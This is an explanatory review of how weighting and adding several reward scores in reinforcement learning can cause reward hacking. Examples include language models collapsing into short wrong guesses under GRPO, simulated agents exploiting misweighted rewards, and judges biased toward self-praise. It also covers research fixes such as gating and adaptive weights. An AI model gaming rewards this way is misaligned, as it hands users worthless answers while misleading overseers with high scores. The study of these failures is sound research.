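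How forgiving the weights are depends on how the dimensions correlate. Dawes compares the totals $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$, in which the weights are reversed. If $X$ and $Y$ have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the two totals is

$$\frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho}.$$

When the dimensions are unrelated, the correlation between the two totals is 0.80. It rises to 0.93 at $\rho = 0.5$, because an answer that is good on one dimension tends to be good on the other and so ranks highly on either total. It drops to 0.50 at $\rho = -0.5$, and at $\rho = -0.8$ the two totals are uncorrelated. In the first example of a multi-attribute reward, correctness and brevity had a correlation of −0.98 across answers A, B and C, which is why swapping the two weights reversed the ranking.

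A fixed list of options also limits the harm a wrong weight can do. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and the city could not agree on one. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets for their power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They gave the three dimensions equal weight because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The city adopted the top-scoring bullet, which was better on all three than the one the police were using. Dawes points out that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

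### When the system creates its own options

Dawes also predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that 28 of 30 happy couples made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. These couples were not trying to score well on the formula, but a couple who wanted a higher score could get one by never discussing anything they disagreed about.

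Training does push a policy toward a higher score, and this can remove the positive correlations between dimensions that limit the harm from wrong weights. Dawes mentions a similar effect in admissions. Among the students a university accepts, test scores and grades tend to correlate negatively, since an applicant with poor grades gets in only with strong test scores. Training should have a comparable effect once the policy has made all the improvements that don't lower any dimension, because it can then raise one dimension only by lowering another.

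The ten-unit example shows how much this matters. The policy again divides ten units of space among three dimensions that are equally valuable, but this time the proxy includes all three and doubles the weight of the first. If the value of each dimension is the square root of its units, the policy maximises

$$2\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \sqrt{x_3}.$$

At the best split, moving a little space from one dimension to another gains nothing. This requires $x_1$ to be four times as large as each of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the policy's split is 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67. The true total is then 5.16 instead of 5.48, a loss of about 6%. If the first weight were only 10% too high, the loss would be 0.1%.

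The flatness here and the correlation of 0.80 above both come from the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights. With square roots, the fraction of the true value retained is the cosine between the true weights and the proxy weights, which falls slowly as the angle grows from zero. For true weights (1, 1, 1) and proxy weights (2, 1, 1), it is 0.94. When the dimensions are unrelated, the correlation between two totals is also the cosine between their weights, which is 0.80 for (1, 2) and (2, 1).

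Square roots have strongly diminishing returns. Raising the exponent from ½ towards 1 makes extra units almost as useful as the first ones, and the policy's response to the doubled weight becomes more extreme:

| Value of $x$ units | Units for the overweighted dimension | Units for each of the others | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{0.5}$ | 6.67 | 1.67 | 6% |
| $x^{0.8}$ | 9.41 | 0.29 | 14% |
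| $x^{0.9}$ | 9.98 | 0.01 | 10% |
| $x$ | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, everything goes to the first dimension and the others get nothing. With linear returns, the overall score doesn't reflect this, just as it doesn't when a dimension is omitted.

With linear returns, the policy puts all ten units into the dimension with the highest proxy weight. Suppose the third dimension is truly worth 0.6 per unit and the others are worth 1. Raising the third dimension's proxy weight to 0.99 changes nothing, but at 1.01 the policy moves all ten units to it, and true value falls from 10 to 6. A developer who tried several weights below 1 would see no sign of this drop.

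### Misweighted rewards in simulations

Dawes's subjects chose among fixed options. Pan and colleagues instead trained agents by trial and error, which let the agents find options nobody had listed. Their 2022 experiments used small neural networks, and language models raise complications that these simulations lack. Four of their nine faulty rewards kept the right dimensions but gave one of them too little weight:

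| Simulation | Underweighted dimension | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Avoiding hard acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Avoiding lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic control | Public health | No |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Smooth movement | No |

The other five faulty rewards measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them lowered the true reward. The difference fits Dawes and Corrigan's remark that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at". But nine hand-built rewards in four simulations are too few to establish a rule, and some of the weights may have been further off than others.

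In Riverraid, the harm from underweighting smooth movement also depends on how long training lasts. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks in their main comparison. When they varied the length of training instead, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell.

For each reward, the researchers increased the number of parameters in the network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest example is the traffic reward based on average speed. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the other traffic moved faster but the car's passengers never reached their destination. Underweighting lane changes produced the same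 kind of sudden drop in true reward.

A correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection. It was positive in most environments, even where the true reward fell, and was usually somewhat lower after training than before. Pan and colleagues report the total true reward, which does not show whether the harm in the lane-change case was limited to lane changes or also affected commute times.

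They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a policy that people had checked. On two traffic tasks with misweighted rewards, one detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. On the epidemic task, where the reward ignored political cost, the figure was 45%, worse than guessing. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task.

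### Giving weight to a means

Some things should get no weight because they matter only for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that giving such a thing even a small weight can be disastrous. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

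Their argument separates the reward of a situation, $r$, from its value, $V_*$. The reward is what the situation is worth in itself. The value also includes what an ideal agent can expect to gain afterwards, compared with its long-run average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The proof uses a world with three states: a waiting state, a means and a goal. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then reaches the means, where it receives a reward of $-1$ per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the waiting state.

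Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. An ideal agent spends on average 100 steps waiting, one at the means and one at the goal, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. A proxy with 3% conflation looks almost the same as the true reward:

| | Waiting | Means | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, compared with waiting | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |

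An agent that keeps returning to the goal earns a proxy reward of about 1.0 per step, but one that stays at the means earns 1.9. Training on the proxy therefore favours staying at the means forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

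The $2e$ bound still holds. The largest error in the table is about 3 points, so the bound allows a loss of up to 6 points per step. The actual loss is about 2. An error of 3 is small compared with the reward of 100 at the goal, but large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy can earn. Whether a weight is "slightly" wrong therefore depends on how often the policy can collect each reward, as well as on the size of the rewards.

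The example is fragile because the agent can reach the most rewarding state only rarely, and can return any number of times to one that is promising but unrewarding. Something similar happened in an earlier experiment, where an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to fetch a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions. It is rewarded when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, which is normally a first step towards resisting for longer. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the first step indefinitely.

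Learned rewards are prone to this mistake because people who compare two clips of behaviour consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, the standard method of fitting a reward model recovers the value rather than the reward. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of the two.

Their theorem about disaster covers only the three-state world, and they expect real learned rewards to fit their definition only loosely. The danger is probably greater for agents on long tasks than for single answers, because a rubric criterion usually gives a single answer credit only once. For example, a policy that gets credit once for "asks a clarifying question" has no reason to keep asking.

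### Keeping several candidate weights

When designers are unsure of the weights, they can keep several candidate sets instead of committing to one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers an agent with two sources that disagree, such as what a person says and what the person does. In one example, an assistant books a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The assistant picks the one-hour flight if the weights strongly favour speed and the nine-hour flight if they strongly favour price. With equal weights it picks the five-hour flight, and with double the weight on time it picks the two-hour flight. Since any of the four could be right, the assistant should ask her.

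Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider errors that strike each weight independently. If such errors are rare, at least one source is probably right about each dimension, but it need not be the same source every time. The agent should then keep every mix of the two. With weights for cake, toast and pasta of (3, 0, 1) from one source and (0, 3, 1) from the other, there are four mixes:

| Cake | Toast | Pasta | Best dish |
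|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Toast |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Cake or toast |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Pasta |

If each source overrated its favourite dish, pasta is best, though neither source nor any average of the two recommends it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where cake and toast require dough, pasta requires flour, and dough cannot be turned back into flour. Agents that kept all four mixes left the flour alone until they knew more, but agents that left out the mix in which both favourites are overrated did not.

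Leaving the flour alone is not always right. If the sources are fairly reliable, the fact that neither recommends pasta is useful information, and the agent should make the dough. For this reason, Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two versions of their method. One keeps the mixes, while the other considers only behaviour in between what the two sources recommend. The second version guarantees a result at least as good, by the true reward, as following the worse source, but that result can still be bad if both sources are bad.

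Keeping several candidates helps only if the agent can use its uncertainty, by waiting, asking or avoiding irreversible steps. An agent that maximises the expected weighted sum gains nothing, because that equals the weighted sum with average weights. In the kitchen example, averaging the four mixes gives (1.5, 1.5, 1), which is also the average of the two sources. Ordinary reward training needs one number for each output, so it would lose most of the benefit. The number of mixes also doubles with each disputed weight, so ten disputed weights give 1,024 mixes.

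### Weighting by reliability

A simpler repair uses a single set of weights, with lower weights for dimensions whose scorers are unreliable. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to safety. Li and colleagues chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, and had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule. People had already marked the better answer in every pair, so Li and colleagues could check how often the ratings on each rule agreed with people's choices.

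The less accurate rules turned out to have more evenly spread ratings. Li and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is the share of answers that received each rating. Entropy is zero if a rule gives every answer the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.84 on one data set and −0.96 on the other. ENCORE therefore sets the weight of rule $k$ to

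$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$ as the default. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 3 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model with eight billion parameters to predict the ten ratings, and combined its predictions in several ways. They then measured how often the total picked the better of two answers in the safety part of the original RewardBench:

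| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4% |
| Random weights on all ten | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Weights set by a trained network | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

These results also show a flat maximum. Going from random weights to the best method adds 4.3 points, less than the 7.8 gained by going from one rule to ten with random weights. Nearly all of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, ENCORE reached 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. Random weights did better than equal ones this time, at 80.6%.

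Low entropy is an imperfect sign of reliability. A rule that rates every answer the same has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A scorer with a confident, consistent bias could also get a high weight. To support the method, Li and colleagues prove that training drives the weight of a high-entropy rule towards zero, but the proof assumes that such a rule does not rate better answers higher, which is the point in question.

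They tested only the reward model and did not train a policy with it. Wrong weights do the least harm when the model only has to choose between two existing answers, so the differences could be larger in training. ENCORE may also give an important attribute, such as privacy, a low weight because it is hard to score reliably. A policy trained with that weight will get little reward for protecting privacy, however much the designers care about it.

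## Can accurate scores still produce a bad result when they are added up?

ENCORE and the other methods above are ways to find better weights or more reliable scorers. Neither helps much if adding the scores is itself the problem. A program can count the words in an answer and check its final result without error, but training on the sum of those two scores can still produce a model whose answers are short and usually wrong.

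### How a sum loses the correct answers

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem four times. Each answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short, and GRPO turns the sums into advantages:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

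The long right answer and the short wrong ones have the same total score, so training reinforces them equally. But training can only make right answers more likely by making long reasoning more likely, and long reasoning succeeds half the time here. Short guesses always earn the brevity point. The two long answers have an average advantage of −0.5 and the guesses have +0.5, so the policy drifts towards guessing.

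Once the policy mostly guesses, it rarely recovers. If all four answers are short and wrong, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If one guess happens to be right, training reinforces that guess and not the reasoning that would solve the next problem. Training can reinforce long correct answers only if they are sampled, and by now they are rare.

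*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an AI agent's reward was a weighted sum of scores for correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302, the scores for behaviour were still climbing but accuracy had started to fall.

### Five training steps

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the change during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems, with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. The format score checks that the reasoning and the answer are each inside the right tags. The lenient length score gives full marks to responses of up to 2,800 tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates) and falls to zero at 3,000, where generation stops.

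Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Responses became much shorter, and soon the most common type was a wrong answer with full marks for format and length. Average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% by the end.

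Yuan and colleagues describe this as a trap. A correct answer in the right format and within the length limit would earn 3 points and the shortcut earns only 2, but the policy stops producing such answers. Their results fit this account on easier problems and contradict it on harder ones. They also trained a model with adaptive weights, described below, that reasons at greater length. On MATH-500, the easiest test set, its three scores add up to 2.72, against 2.65 for the model trained on the sum. Training on the sum had therefore missed a policy with a higher sum. On AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the adaptive model totals 1.16 and the model trained on the sum totals 1.94. Long reasoning often ran out of room there and lost the points for format and length, so the shortcut was the better way to get a high sum.

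### A model with two scores

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026; not the ENCORE team) analyses cases of the second kind, where the shortcut has the higher expected sum. Its model has two yes-or-no scores, $P$ for the primary dimension, such as correctness, and $A$ for an auxiliary one, such as brevity. The policy chooses among a shortcut, a careful attempt and an action that earns nothing. The shortcut and the careful attempt each earn both scores with probability $\eta$. When they don't, the shortcut earns $A$ alone, while the careful attempt earns $P$ alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise nothing.

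An aggregation rule $f(P,A)$ is symmetric if swapping the two scores never changes the result, as with an equally weighted sum. The theorem covers symmetric rules that give a higher reward for one success than for none, and never lower the reward for an extra success. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, regardless of the policy's starting probabilities.

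The proof compares the two actions case by case. They tie when both scores are satisfied. In the remaining cases the shortcut always gets the reward for one success, but the careful attempt gets it only a fraction $\rho$ of the time. The shortcut's expected reward is therefore higher by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big].$$

An output's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the shortcut also has the higher average advantage, no matter how often the policy currently uses each action. Li and colleagues then show that the policy stops using the useless action and replaces the careful one with the shortcut.

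With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the careful attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut only 10%, but the shortcut has the higher expected sum, 1.10 compared with 1.01. If the policy starts with 45% careful attempts and 5% shortcuts, careful attempts become more common at first, but shortcuts later replace them and make up 99% of attempts after about 10,000 updates.

In this model, GRPO correctly finds the action with the highest expected sum, so the result is bad only if the designers' true reward is something else. If the true reward is a weighted sum with weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, the careful attempt is better exactly when $\rho w_P > w_A$, which is impossible with equal weights. The equal sum goes wrong because it rewards the brevity of a wrong answer as much as correctness, whereas most designers would consider a short wrong answer worthless. One could also attribute the problem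 to the scorer's rule, which gives a bare guess full marks for brevity, as in the earlier example of a scorer that only counts words. A different aggregation rule might fix the problem, but counting words more accurately would not.

The theorem describes average updates over unlimited training. It doesn't account for language models getting better at careful reasoning or learning to be both correct and brief. In the theorem's setup, no action reliably earns both points unless $\eta$ is close to 1.

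### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues propose a form of gating, which gives credit for one dimension only when another is satisfied:

$$R = \frac{P\,(1 + cA)}{1 + c}, \qquad c > 0.$$

With $c = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the four-answer example, the long correct answer gets an advantage of +1.5 and each of the others gets −0.5. In the two-score model, the gate leads to the careful attempt from any starting point, as long as $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

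Someone has to decide which score is primary. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each score alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least, because a shortcut usually consists of text that the original model would almost never write. This test picked correctness every time, and training on the other scores moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But like ENCORE's weights, the test favours a broken scorer that gives every output the same mark, since training on that score would not move the policy at all. Designers who already know that correctness comes first can skip the test.

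### Brevity and speed

Brevity and speed are reasonable to reward, since users want both and some correct answers are short and fast. Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. Generation stopped at 512 tokens, and answers under 200 tokens earned the brevity point. The table shows the average answer length in tokens and pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

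| Reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: length | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

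A nine-token answer is a guess inside the required answer template. Training on the sum produced a nearly perfect brevity score by sacrificing correctness. The 4B model still did better than before training, probably because the untrained model was usually cut off before it reached an answer. The gate lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points compared with training on correctness alone, and it shortened answers by 33% and 44%.

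Taking the lower of the two scores also requires correctness, but it failed as badly as the sum. Under this rule, long correct answers and wrong answers both score zero. Only short correct answers are rewarded, and a policy can produce some of those by guessing. The gate preserves careful reasoning by giving long correct answers half marks.

The Lagrangian constraint adjusts the weight on brevity during training to try to make at least half of the answers short. The weight started at 0.5. Once most answers were short, it fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone, but accuracy never recovered. This is good evidence that the policy gets stuck, because it kept guessing after the reward for guessing was gone.

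Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model did not help either. With a weak penalty, the policy still collapsed into guessing, and with a strong one it learned almost nothing.

For programming, Li and colleagues gave the extra point to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the sum lowered pass@4 below the untrained level for both models, from 0.176 to 0.096 for the 1.7B model and from 0.459 to 0.350 for the 4B model. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.355 and 0.595, slightly higher than with training on correctness alone (0.325 and 0.593), and the programs ran 11% to 14% faster. On one problem, the gated model replaced a nested loop with a single pass through the data.

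In the 4B programming run, about 20% of the programs produced with the sum were correct and faster than the reference solution, compared with 21.5% under the gate and 16.4% with correctness alone. The sum lost the correct programs that were slow. This failure is less serious than the pass@4 figures suggest if speed is essential, and more serious if speed is only desirable.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with quality

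Li and colleagues also tested a deliberately flawed reward that gave a point for answering with any negative number. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. These runs show how an aggregation rule performs when one score is useless, so they are weaker evidence about adding up accurate scores. The table again gives pass@4.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
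| Equal sum | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the scores were added, practically every answer became negative. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected the 4B model but not the 1.7B model. With brevity, the same weights had protected neither. Li and colleagues tried five weights for the flawed score on the smaller model, from 0.1 to 0.5. The lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with accuracy of 2% or 3%, compared with 31% with the correctness score alone.

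A model with 30 billion parameters took longer to fail. When trained on the sum, it stayed within 2% of the correctness-only run's accuracy for most of training, then fell to 6% of that accuracy. A short trial would have suggested that the larger model was safe.

In the programming version, programs earned the point by stopping within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. With the sum, pass@4 fell to zero for the 1.7B model and 0.108 for the 4B model, compared with 0.335 and 0.585 with the gate.

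Li and colleagues also added scores for brevity and negative answers together to the correctness score. Accuracy ended below 2% in both models. The flawed score for negative answers had already reduced it to 2% or 3% on its own, so brevity could barely lower it further, and the experiment can't show whether the two faults compound. With the gate, the models kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy they reached with correctness alone.

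### Why a small weight can have a large effect

Even a small weight on brevity can have a large effect, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, but two of them are short. The short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, which gives the short ones an advantage of +1.62. With a weight of 0.001, their advantage would still be +1.62. On problems that the policy can't yet solve, lowering the weight therefore changes nothing unless it is set to zero.

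Without this division, a small auxiliary weight would work much better in the two-score model. The careful attempt wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary one is below $\rho$, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are safe if careful reasoning succeeds more than one time in nine. Li and colleagues trained language models without the division, but only with equal weights, and those runs failed. Using unequal weights without the division would be a simple alternative to the gate, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

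### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the sum but recalculate its weights as training proceeds. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), multiplies three factors for each dimension $i$:

$$S_i = \ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big), \quad V_i = 1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}, \quad P_i = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dimension's recent average score, $\bar\mu$ the average over all dimensions, $\sigma_i$ the spread of its scores and $\Delta_i$ its latest change. The first factor is large for a dimension that lags behind the others, the second for one whose scores vary a lot, and the third for one that is stagnating or getting worse. AMRP then scales the products so that the weights average 1.

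The correction can be strong. At step 40 of the failed run, accuracy was 0.09 and the other two scores averaged about 0.94. If no score were changing, AMRP would weight accuracy at about 2.9 and each of the others at less than 0.1, so a correct answer with bad formatting would earn far more than a wrong answer with perfect formatting.

The table gives average scores, as percentages, over the three mathematics test sets for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

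| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to the others recovered less than half of the loss. AMRP raised accuracy above its starting level, but its format and length scores were about 24 points lower than with equal weights. On AIME, only 42.7% of its responses had the right format, compared with 93.4%. Yuan and colleagues explain that responses to hard problems often reach the 3,000-token limit before closing their tags, so they lose both the format and length scores. This tradeoff seems good for a person reading the answers, but bad for software that rejects anything without the right tags.

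The trade-off was not always necessary. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.9% to 18.6% and left the other scores almost unchanged. In a task that required answers with citations, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved in both correctness (from 38.4 to 43.7) and citations (from 63.7 to 74.6). Equal weights had encouraged a different shortcut in this task. One response cited the passage that named the right person, Rob Davies, but described a government department and never gave his name.

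AMRP helped least when the dimensions already rose together. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by one reward model. Equal weights worked well, and AMRP added only about half a point out of 100. This fits Dawes's finding that weights matter little when dimensions correlate. But the same reward model also did the final scoring, so the test could not detect harm that its scores don't reflect.

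AMRP gives more weight to whichever dimension is behind, without any information about which dimension matters most. A dimension may lag because its scorer is too strict, or vary because its scorer is noisy, and AMRP would raise its weight in both cases. ENCORE, by contrast, lowers the weight of a rule whose ratings are widely spread. AMRP is the better choice if the scores are accurate, as they mostly are in mathematics, but it is risky otherwise.

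The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the main results come from single runs. Average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the settings Yuan and colleagues tried, and the headline result is the highest of these. Every setting still beat equal weights by a wide margin.

### Normalising each dimension separately

Another fix is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the dimension with the most variable scores dominates GRPO's advantages. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The method instead calculates a separate advantage for each dimension and adds those, which makes both correlations 0.71.

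Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate into Japanese, using scores for accuracy and readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability of its output from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability scorer gave high marks to English text, so the trained model sometimes left the text untranslated. A language model acting as judge rated its output above the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, accuracy rose slightly, to 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's output higher 68.8% of the time.

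Part of that harm came from the faulty scorer, and fixing it gave most of the improvement that normalising had given. In translation into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of output in the wrong language from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge rated the two methods almost equally.

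Liu and colleagues developed GDPO, which also normalises each dimension separately and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. They trained reasoning models on mathematics, with a reward point for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all the length points within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness recovered better under GDPO. The model's accuracy on AIME was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

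On a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Liu and colleagues got a better result by giving the length point only to correct answers. Under GRPO, this rule is the same as the gate with $c=1$. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Normalising also helped in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. With equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second model's prediction rather than with a group of other outputs. Much of the harm in the GRPO run therefore came from how GRPO processes the sum, though none of the three runs matched the untrained model's 55.9%.

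In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum. With the brevity point, pass@4 was 0.151 for the 1.7B model and 0.217 for the 4B model. The two scores were already on the same scale, so normalising had no mismatch to correct, and it can give too much weight to a rare kind of success. Suppose six of eight answers are long and right, one is long and wrong, and one is short and wrong. Under the plain sum, the six right answers and the short wrong answer all get +0.35. Under MO-GRPO, the short wrong answer gets +0.85 in total because it is the only short one, while each right answer gets +0.19.

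The theorem about symmetric rules does not cover MO-GRPO, which never forms a single reward. In simulations of the two-score model with $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, MO-GRPO ended at the shortcut when $\eta$ was below 0.18. Above that, the outcome depended on the starting point. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO. GDPO's extra step rescales all the advantages in a batch together, so it would not remove the side effect.

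Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every dimension equal influence can be wrong when one matters more than another, such as safety over style. They suggest adding weights after normalising but did not test them.

### How far do these results reach?

Li and colleagues used only yes-or-no scores, so a nine-token guess earned as much for brevity as a 199-token solution. The translation results show that continuous scores can cause the same kind of harm. The gate is harder to extend to tasks like essay writing, because it needs a dimension with a clear pass or fail, and an essay has no final answer to check. Li and colleagues also leave open what to do when several dimensions are equally important.

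The strictness of the extra reward matters at least as much as its form. A 200-token limit rules out many full solutions to hard problems. Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for most, and their models lost far less accuracy. In the two-score model, a higher $\eta$ also slows the takeover. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, one simulated policy needed a million updates to reach the shortcut. DeepSeek's equal sum of accuracy and format probably caused no such collapse for the same reason, since a correct solution can follow a format without losing any reasoning.

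Other models lost less accuracy when brevity was the extra reward. Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 0.766 when trained on correctness alone. When a point for answers under 128 tokens was added to the correctness reward, accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 because the model learned to reason within the limit. Accuracy reached 0.627 with the gate and stayed above 0.6 with the Lagrangian constraint, which had failed on both Qwen models. The 30-billion-parameter model had a looser limit of 512 tokens. Its accuracy was 0.708 on correctness alone, 0.663 with the gate and 0.579 with the sum. Its typical answer shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then grew again and kept fluctuating.

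These runs changed the model, the limit and sometimes the problems together, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from size. A more capable model solves more problems at the first attempt and more of them briefly, which raises both $\rho$ and $\eta$ and should weaken the incentive to take the shortcut. But developers tend to train capable models on problems that are still hard for those models, which lowers both again.

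When problems are hard, the collapse can also be difficult to detect from accuracy. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems of which it could initially solve only about 6%. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 20.1%. Training on the sum raised it to 17.2%, even though the typical answer was then eight tokens long.

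## What happens when the scorer for one dimension is biased, and does the harm grow with training?

Adding up accurate scores can already push a policy into guessing, and real scorers also make mistakes. Language models acting as judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. The effect of any one bias is hard to measure because a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around both problems in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a judge.

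### A judge with one known bias

Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One gives an answer a clean score from 0 to 1 based on its rubric. The other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a single feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the clean score separately.

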